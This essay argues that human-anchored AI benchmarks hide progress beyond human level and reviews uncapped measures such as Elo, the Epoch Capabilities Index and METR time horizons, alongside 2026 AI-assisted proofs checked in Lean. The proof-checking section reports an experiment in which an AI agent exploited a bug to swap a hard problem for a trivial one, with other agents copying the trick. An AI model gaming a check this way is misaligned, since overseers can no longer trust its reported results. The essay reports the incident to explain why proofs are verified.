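*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* also requires a lead over groups of experts, but the margin it uses can grow just because the testers add more tasks. Another problem is that its quality scores run from 0 to 1, so if a team of experts averages 0.95, no system can lead it by more than 0.05. The scale's author, Przemyslaw Chojecki, also allows the best automated systems to replace the experts as the baseline. That would keep the standard demanding as AI improved, but it would no longer compare AI with people.

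### Is there such a thing as human level?

All these definitions assume that better-chosen humans make a better standard. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar argues that even a representative human baseline wouldn't be enough, because human performance depends on the mix of tasks. People fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine, and do well at everyday conversation partly because their surroundings have prepared them for it. "Human-level" is therefore not a single property, and a meaningful claim about AGI has to state the tasks, how often each kind comes up, the measure of performance and the resources available.

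A small change in the mix of tasks can reverse the result. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and a system completes every office task but no spatial puzzles. It passes if 92% of the tasks are office work and fails if 88% are.

Majumdar is right that "human-level" means little without these details, but comparisons with humans can include them. ARC-AGI-3, for example, has a fixed set of games, a stated group of players and a published scoring rule. His argument also applies to every notion of general ability, so a standard that didn't mention humans would need the same details. The argument is a good reason to define human comparisons more carefully, but not to give them up.

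*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues, is more critical of humans, arguing that their abilities are specialised rather than general. It gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history but plays much worse than the best computer programs. Programs that can beat him are not particularly hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

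Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, replied that brains are "extremely general" and that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues summarise the argument, which Elon Musk also supported, as saying that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Hassabis accepted one practical limit, the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

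What people can do within real limits matters more for measurement than what they could do without them. But machines have limits too, so no machine would be general by such a strict standard either. The chess example does more to undermine the idea that human ability is a natural place to end a scale, because the best human player is already well below the best machines.

Their own proposal still uses people as a reference point, since it calls for a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do". But their measure, the speed of learning, could distinguish systems far beyond human level. For example, one system might learn an unfamiliar programming language in an hour and another in a minute. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, though, and the system that learns programming languages faster might take longer to learn surgery.

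Defenders of the human standard can reply that AGI was never meant to be the limit of intelligence. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue in a 2026 *Nature* commentary, summarised by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, that general intelligence doesn't have to exceed human ability. They propose three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They think the leading language models have already reached the first two. The top tier is called "superhuman", but a few humans have made such breakthroughs, so it is the level of the most exceptional people.

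A more practical reply is that the right comparison depends on the decision. A village without a doctor should compare an AI's diagnoses with what the villagers would do without it. A teaching hospital should compare them with those of its own specialists, using their usual equipment and software. The same AI could be well worth using in the village but not in the hospital. These comparisons should change as people and their tools improve, so they help with current decisions but are unsuitable for tracking AI progress over many years.

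## Whether a cap in the definition implies a limit on intelligence

On a chart of scores over time, a capped human-anchored measure climbs for a few years and then stays flat at its maximum, which makes it look as if AI stopped improving once it was about as intelligent as people.

Few people would defend that conclusion if they saw the argument written out:

1. Scores on human-anchored tests level off at 100%.
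2. A score of 100% means human level.
3. So the intelligence of AI systems levels off at human level.

The mistake is in the second line. A score of 100% means that a system is *at least* at human level, but the conclusion follows only if the score means *exactly* human level. Under the capped ratio $\min(1, a/h)$, for example, a score of 1 shows only that the system's result $a$ is no lower than the human result $h$. Statisticians call such data censored, which means that the true value is known to lie beyond some point, but how far beyond was not recorded.

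Suppose two companies each test a new system every year. Company A's systems double in ability each year, while Company B's stop improving after the third year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, ability relative to humans | 25% | 50% | 100% | 200% | 400% |
| Company B, ability relative to humans | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Published score of both | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

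The published scores are identical, so the flat part of the curve is no evidence for a plateau and no evidence against one.

### Three causes of a flat curve

If a capped definition makes scores level off, the raw results may already contain evidence of further progress, such as GPT-6 Astra's move counts on ARC-AGI-3.

Even the raw results don't help if a test is so easy that the system gets every question right. Errors in the answer key can produce the same effect at a lower score. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system gets 96%.

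The remaining possibility is a real plateau, in which new systems are no better than old ones even where there is plenty of room to improve. Several observations help to tell these causes apart:

| Observation | Capped definition | Test too easy | Real plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw results on the same test | can keep improving | already at the maximum | stop short of the maximum |
| Harder questions | newer systems answer more | newer systems answer more | newer systems do no better |
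| Contests between old and new systems | newer systems usually win | newer systems usually win at a hard enough game | about even |
| Speed and cost | may improve | may improve | may improve |

Harder questions are the best evidence of ability above human level. Where nobody can write them, contests are useful if the game is difficult enough. Noughts and crosses is too easy, because two perfect players always draw, however much their other abilities differ.

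Speed and cost are weaker evidence. A faster chip lets the same system finish sooner, so AI could get faster and cheaper even if its abilities plateau. Falling costs still matter in practice, because a company that can afford one copy of a system today may be able to afford a thousand in a few years.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for a plateau because it has a large supply of very hard questions and computers can check the answers. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery in 2025. Between September and November 2026, AI solved or helped to solve several famous open problems, which it should not have been able to do if its mathematical ability had levelled off at the level of that test.

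The Navier–Stokes prize problem is to determine whether a smooth fluid flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person would work in 440 years.

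Mathematicians had already done some of the groundwork. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted results on related equations from his work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Their approach, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, starts with a flow and repeatedly adds small, localised, rapidly varying corrections (Tao, 2026). The slower-varying parts of the flow amplify each correction exponentially until it dominates, and then the next round begins. Earlier work in this style needed a rougher outside force, but Alpöge and Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, made the method work with a smooth one. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it.

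On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) describes this proof as stronger than OpenAI's result. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge also used AI heavily in a proof with Matei Coiculescu for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction.

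Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

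Alpöge released a proof on the same day as the Navier–Stokes result. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, starting from a simpler problem he thought was analogous. Claude then did much of the technical work, including in areas of number theory that Alpöge had not mastered.

The VP versus VNP problem, which had been open since the late 1970s, concerns how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ is $ad - bc$. The permanent is the same expression without the minus sign, $ad + bc$. For a 20 × 20 matrix, both definitions involve about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a known shortcut computes the determinant in several thousand steps. AI-written proofs now show that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. As the matrix grows, the number of steps must eventually exceed any fixed power of its size. Aaronson's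 *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) records that Anthropic and then OpenAI released the proofs on November 23.

A bakery that wants to earn as much as possible from limited flour and oven time has a linear programming problem. Efficient methods already existed, but their guaranteed number of steps depended on how many digits the numbers in the problem had. On November 24, OpenAI released an efficient method whose guarantee does not depend on the number of digits. OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron. This matters because a popular linear programming method moves along these edges. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls these the two big open problems in optimisation.

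### How people checked the proofs

Most of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this is a much stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. It also takes time, and Buckmaster held back one of his September results because its Lean check had not finished, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

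The Riemann proof was the hardest to check, since Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

- **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained the Riemann hypothesis in a form that experts had examined.
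- **The code runs.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- **It proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- **Every step is valid.** Several proof checkers accepted the export. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

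Comparing the statements can catch a form of cheating that AI agents have used. *From AGI to ASI* describes an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick, although several objected and tried to alert the organisers.

Using many checkers guards against errors in any one of them. Breitner, who wrote one of the two formally verified checkers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such software during 2026. He says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

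### What the proofs show about a plateau

These results are strong evidence that AI's mathematical ability kept growing after a human-anchored test could no longer measure the growth. Companies might publicise only the famous problems that happen to suit AI, which is a reasonable worry about any single success but a less convincing one for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, as pointing out that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign more often than any other. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in about 2035.

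Humans helped with these results, so it is hard to say how far AI alone has come. Alpöge chose the starting point for the Riemann proof, and the work on fluids drew on an existing research programme. But the most plausible explanation for so many breakthroughs in three months is that mathematicians had much better tools. They had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and their own ability did not suddenly improve in 2026.

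Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. Chess is also a useful comparison because programs kept improving long after matches against the world champion stopped being informative.

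### Is human level a natural place to stop?

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people overestimate the differences between human minds. We tend to put a "village idiot" at one end of the intelligence scale and Einstein at the other. On a scale that included mice, chimpanzees and all possible machines, the two would be almost at the same point. Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). If the human range is so narrow, it would be a strange coincidence for progress in AI to end inside it.

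Bostrom argues that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since we started one soon after we evolved the ability. Our brains also have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, limits that don't apply to a data centre.

The historical evidence supports part of this view. AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to cross the human range at several tasks. Progress from beginner to superhuman play took about 49 years in chess and roughly 30 in Go. In one well-known test of image recognition, AI took only about three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. The human range therefore isn't always narrow when measured in years of research, but AI did not stop at the top of the range in any of these cases. The sample is small and includes only tasks at which AI has caught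 up with people.

A different argument starts from what computers can do and brains cannot. *From AGI to ASI* lists six advantages of digital minds:

- they can take in and produce information faster, reading several books in seconds;
- they can think faster, or consider more possibilities at once;
- they can have much larger working memories and memorise much more;
- they can move to better hardware;
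- they can make exact copies of themselves, including everything they have learned;
- they can share experience directly, so that one copy's learning improves the others.

All six advantages grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing power for the same money, spending on them grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives a yearly growth factor of about 11, which they round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, companies could run ten billion copies of a system for every one they can run today. Even if each copy were only as capable as a typical person, the whole group might be more capable than that.

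This is a good argument for large gains in how much work AI can do, but a weaker one for gains in how hard that work can be. A billion copies of one model probably have similar blind spots, so if one misses an idea, the rest may too. Genewein and colleagues treat the value of very large groups of similar AIs as an open question. They still think AI is unlikely to plateau near human level, at least if groups of AIs count as well as individual systems.

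### Why a plateau might happen anyway

Some reasons to expect a plateau are more serious than the shape of a capped curve. Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and a system that learns from people may end up about as good as people. Companies may also run out of new high-quality text later this decade, and models that train carelessly on their own output can get worse. Giving today's models more time to think helps only up to a point.

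However, AI can also learn without human examples. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. It used its current skill to guide a search for better moves, learned from the results, and repeated the process. Similar training is possible wherever a computer can judge the result. For example, a model can attempt a proof many times and learn from the attempts that a checker such as Lean accepts.

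Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind hypothesizes a deeper limit, called the abstraction barrier. Computers manipulate symbols, but he argues that an experiencing agent must first connect those symbols to the physical world. Humans developed concepts such as force and causality over thousands of years, and models learned them from human writing. On this view, AI can combine human concepts very well but cannot invent fundamentally new ones, so it is superhuman only in speed and memory.

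*From AGI to ASI* illustrates this with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that this model could work out general relativity, but no human could have done it from those texts either. It took more than two centuries of experiments and new mathematics to get from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's. Demis Hassabis has suggested a fairer test, which is whether an AI could discover general relativity with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025, he thought the answer was clearly no.

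The 2026 proofs do not settle whether AI can invent fundamentally new concepts. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect the Riemann proof to contain new ideas, but mathematicians still have to explain them, and they may turn out to be clever combinations of old ones. Even if AI cannot invent such concepts, that would be a strange reason to expect a plateau at human parity as most definitions describe it, because hardly any humans have invented a concept as fundamental as force. A system that never does so, but can prove the Riemann hypothesis, is already far beyond a well-educated adult in mathematics.

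The physical world also limits how fast AI can progress. An AI might propose a thousand new drugs in an afternoon, but testing whether one prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. Many experiments have to wait for cells to grow or chemicals to react, and computers cannot simulate organisms or economies precisely enough to replace every experiment. If AI needs experiments to form and test new concepts, its intelligence may grow only as fast as those experiments allow. This is a good reason to expect slower progress in medicine than in mathematics, but it does not set a level at which progress must stop.

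Mathematics is therefore the most favourable case for AI, since it needs no laboratory and has reliable checkers. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything "you can definitely test", including AI research. Most of the other achievements Genewein and colleagues mention can also be definitely tested, such as faster algorithms, improved chip circuits and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. There is much less evidence about diplomacy or philosophy, where nobody can quickly establish who was right. AI could remain near human level in those fields for a long time while going far beyond it in others.

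### The opposite mistake

It would be just as wrong to infer unlimited growth from a scale that has no top. A thermometer could have marks up to a million degrees, but that wouldn't make the kettle any hotter. Intelligence probably does have limits, and one formal measure even has a theoretical maximum. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all tasks that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks:

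$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is a task together with its environment, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect there. A task whose shortest description is 10 bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of its experience and plans accordingly. No real computer could run AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, so the measure is a theoretical guide rather than a usable test. Physics also imposes limits, including the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation requires. All these limits are far above human level, so intelligence can go well beyond human level without being unlimited.

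### What the misreading costs

Anyone who treats human level as the end of the scale is likely to stop forecasting there. A prediction that AI will score 95% on a human-anchored test by 2028 doesn't help a health service or an army decide what to prepare for in 2030. If the score then reaches 100% and stays there for two years, planners might conclude they have time to adjust, even though the systems are improving faster than before.

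Rules can have the same gap. Suppose a law requires a safety inspection when a system reaches AGI and imposes no further duties. A company could pass the inspection with a system slightly better than its own staff, then build one a hundred times as capable without triggering another inspection. Nuclear regulators use more than one threshold. They treat uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched, while weapons-grade material is usually around 90%. Yudkowsky also uses this comparison, likening the Riemann proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. The uranium might not be immediately deadly, but the same process could soon make something that was.

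A capped measure could help cause a real plateau. Developers decide which changes to keep by testing whether they improve a system. Genewein and colleagues warn that comparisons with humans will not provide a useful signal once all the candidate systems are superhuman, which could slow progress or even make systems worse.

The misreading also encourages people to imagine a single transformation, in which AGI arrives and society then adapts. Genewein and colleagues think a series of transformations may be more likely, as AI causes breakthroughs in one field after another. Retraining office workers might be a sensible response to AI that matches an accountant, but it would do little to prepare a country for AI that can design new weapons.

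## Task-based scales that continue past human level

To prepare for AI well beyond human level, governments and developers need a measure that keeps rising after AI overtakes people. Chess-style ratings, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon are three candidates. None has a maximum score, but a scale without one can still stop being informative.

### What the measure has to supply

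A measure of ability beyond human level needs a unit other than a share of people or of human tasks, because a share can't exceed 100%. It also needs tasks harder than any person can do, or the strongest systems will all get full marks. Someone or something must be able to check the answers, even though no person could have produced them. The tasks must also be varied enough for a high score to indicate general ability.

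In a narrow field, it can be easy to build a test that continues past human level, but its tasks will lack variety. For example, a person with pen and paper has no hope of finding the two prime factors of a 100-digit number, but a computer can check an answer at once by multiplying the factors. Difficulty can be measured by the number of digits, which has no maximum. However, a program that can factor longer numbers than any other may be unable to do anything else. Adding tasks from diplomacy and business strategy would make the test much broader, but their answers are much harder to check.

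*From AGI to ASI* calls designing a finite, practical benchmark for general superhuman intelligence "an unsolved open problem". Genewein and colleagues point out that once comparisons with human answers no longer help, people also can't judge the system's answers fast enough. Automatic judges are faster, but their designers mostly anticipate ordinary behaviour, so a powerful system can find strategies the judges weren't built to detect.

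Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways forward, one of which is to have machines produce the tests. Two systems could compete in a game, or one system could set problems for another to solve. They give *SuperARC* as an example. It generates puzzles automatically and controls the difficulty of each one through the length of the shortest program that describes it.

Another option is to measure how well a system compresses files. The better a system predicts each next part of a file, the less space it needs to store the file, so the compressed size measures how well it predicts. The size is measured in bits, and a computer can check the result by decompressing the file and comparing it with the original. However, every file has a shortest possible description, and no general method can find its length. If two systems both compress a file to 10 megabytes, they may be equally weak, or the file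 may have no more structure to find.

The other suggestion is to give AI an open-ended goal that requires general intelligence, such as advancing science. Evaluators then wouldn't have to keep writing harder questions, because science won't run out of them soon. But feedback would be slow and noisy, since a system might work for months before anyone can tell whether it has achieved something, and luck affects when discoveries happen.

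### Elo ratings

In a contest, the opponent sets the difficulty, so the test gets harder as the players improve. Elo ratings, which already appear in tests of paid work, turn the results into a scale. The formula for player A's expected score against player B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. After each game, a player's rating changes by

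$$K \times (\text{actual score} - \text{expected score})$$

where $K$ controls how fast ratings move. For top chess players, it is 10.

Magnus Carlsen reached a rating of 2,882 in 2014, the highest any human has achieved. Stockfish is rated roughly 3,600 on lists of chess programs. For that 718-point gap, the formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.016 per game, or roughly three draws and 97 losses in 100 games. A single draw against Stockfish would raise his rating by almost 5 points.

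This calculation is less reliable than it looks because the two ratings come from different lists. Carlsen's rating comes from games against people, and Stockfish's comes from games against other programs. Elo ratings are meaningful only as differences within a group of players. Adding 1,000 points to every program's rating would not change the predictions for games between programs, but it would make the comparison with Carlsen absurd. Connecting the lists requires games between people and programs, and few serious ones have been played recently. If the lists are out of line by up to 200 points either way, Carlsen's expected score could be from 0.5% to 5%.

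Systems that play only one another can also share a weakness that none of them exploits. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally plays far better than any professional. He used a strategy that researchers had discovered by training another program to beat KataGo. KataGo's high rating accurately reflected its games against ordinary opponents, but it was a poor guide to how the program would do against Pelrine.

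A single rating also can't show that wins run in a cycle. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, all three can end up with the same rating, even though every pairing has a clear favourite.

### What draws do to the scale

AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish and lost 6, but this corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points because the other 839 games were draws. That figure predicts the score of another match. Leaving out the draws gives a lead of 565 points, which predicts who would win a game that isn't drawn.

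Draws become more of a problem as players approach perfection. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a perfect player never loses, and an opponent who draws a share $d$ of their games holds its lead to

$$400 \log_{10}\left(\frac{2-d}{d}\right)$$

| Share of games the opponent draws | Perfect player's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|
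| 10% | 512 |
| 50% | 191 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 99% | 3 |

Perfect play has a finite rating, even though the Elo formula has no maximum. A program near that rating could improve a great deal in other ways, for example by using a thousandth of the computing power, and still gain hardly any points. Organisers of computer tournaments reduce draws by starting games from unbalanced positions and letting each program play both sides. This makes small differences visible again, but only until both programs play those positions perfectly too.

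Perfect play sets an upper limit on chess skill, but nobody knows where that limit is, and nobody can build a perfect player to test how close today's programs are to it. Genewein and colleagues note that provably perfect chess requires searching the whole game tree, which is out of reach even for very advanced computers.

Chess has results that can be checked without a human judge. Its main defect as a measure of intelligence is that it tests skill at only one game. A large collection of contests would be more general, but someone would have to decide how much each one counts, and many important skills, such as treating patients, aren't contests.

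### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Skills without a winner and a loser need another method. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies item response theory, which estimates ability from the difficulty of the questions a system answers, to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI score), and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, $\alpha_b$, is how sharply scores rise around the 50% point, where capability equals difficulty. WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability better, but it saturates sooner.

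Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a new model and a much older one may have no useful test in common. The index can still compare them because it links benchmarks through models tested on more than one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this method. The next table is an invented example in which both tests have a slope of 0.1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 100.

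| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 100 |
| B | 90% | 20% | 122 |
| C | not taken | 80% | 150 |

Model B scores 90% on the easy test, which puts it 22 points above that test, at 122. It scores 20% on the hard test, which puts that test 14 points above B, at 136. Model C is 14 points above the hard test, at 150, so it is 50 points ahead of A, although A and C never took the same test. The real index makes all these estimates at once, and it drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

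Epoch AI sets its scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. Developers began to rely more on reasoning models and reinforcement learning around the same time.

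This calculation doesn't use human performance, so the index isn't capped at human level. Epoch AI explains that, "as with Elo scores", it has no maximum value.

### When the questions run out

An ECI score still depends on benchmarks that are difficult for the model. With a slope of 0.1, a model 40 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2% on it, and a model 60 points above should score 99.8%. That 20-point difference equals the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but it changes the benchmark score by only 1.6 percentage points, which is too little to detect if 2% of the official answers are wrong.

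Psychologists have the same problem when a clever child takes an easy test. A comment on *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that item response theory measures how much information a question provides about ability. For a question with a given slope, this information is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance of a correct answer. It is greatest at 50% and about 25 times smaller at 99%, so a tester would need about 25 times as many of these easy questions to measure ability equally well.

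Epoch AI includes a model in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that got full marks on every benchmark would therefore have no ECI score. Its results would show that it was very capable, but they would fit an ECI score of 300 about as well as one of 3,000.

Some benchmarks are already at or near their maximum score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks, but someone has to write them and know the answers. The open problems that AI solved in late 2026 are hard enough, and Lean can check the proofs, but each problem becomes useless as a test once its proof is public.

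### Is an ECI point always the same size?

In theory, Epoch AI says, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive at 100 and at 140. This assumes that the logistic formula has the right shape. Suppose four models have scores of 130, 140, 150 and 160. We could convert every score $C$ to $2^{C/10}$ and rewrite the formula so that it still predicted the same benchmark results. Each model would then score twice as high as the one before it, instead of 10 points higher. We couldn't tell from the data which description of their capabilities was right.

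In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a proper unit, as temperature has degrees Celsius. Benchmarks usually put models in the right order, but a small gain in score can reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. With only the order, he writes, we can't answer questions such as whether progress is accelerating.

He is right that the size of an ECI point is partly a convention, which is a reason to be careful with claims about acceleration. But the index is still worth keeping because it ranks models above human level, which a capped score can't do, and because its predictions can be tested. If a model with a score of 150 does much worse than expected on a new benchmark of known difficulty, something is wrong with the estimate.

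Measuring ability with a single number also assumes that the same tasks are difficult for every model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an unofficial version of the index that adds several levels of human ability to the scale. It calls putting people and AI on a single line "arguably quite objectionable", since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, and instead estimates four abilities for each model or person. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a specialised model can get a low general score despite excelling in its own field.

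### METR's time horizon

A task that takes a professional two hours is easier for most people to understand than an ECI score of 154. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. An AI system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

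The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

- **3 seconds:** choosing which of four files is a shell script, going by their names.
- **9 minutes:** fixing a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules.
- **56 minutes:** writing a program that converts data to another format, with only examples to show the rules.
- **8 hours:** making a financial program run 30 times as fast.

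Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The participants had about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people need 2 hours and 8 hours, the task counts as 4 hours long. The AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

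$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the AI's 50% horizon (the value of $t$ at which its success rate is 50%), and $\beta$ is how quickly that rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same logistic shape as in the ECI, but with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

METR also reports the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, which Kwa and colleagues found to be roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. An AI with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would therefore complete about 80% of 2-hour tasks and, if the curve continued, 20% of 50-hour tasks. The 80% figure is more useful to a manager who wants to delegate work, although many jobs require a success rate much higher than 80%.

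A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes, so it might finish an 8-hour task in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

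### The figures for 2026

When Kwa and colleagues published their results in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 4.9 hours by November 2025, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she warns against taking that number literally, since METR had few very long tasks and often could only guess how long they would take people. But she concluded that her forecast was much too low, and Clark, in *Import AI 448*, quotes her new guess of over 100 hours.

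METR was running out of hard tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more (uncertainty range 8.5 to 55 hours). Metavert notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR released a harder set of tasks on November 20, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

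The new set also includes work that requires judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects this to training, since reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. The tasks that are easiest to mark automatically are also the easiest to train on, so a benchmark that contains only such tasks will favour AI and make its general ability easy to overestimate.

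### How far to trust an hour

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR happened to time unusually fast or slow people, the horizons could all be off by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

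The choice of people can matter even more. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. An AI with an 18-hour horizon in contractor time might have a 1-hour horizon in maintainer time. METR's human participants start without knowing the project, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers.

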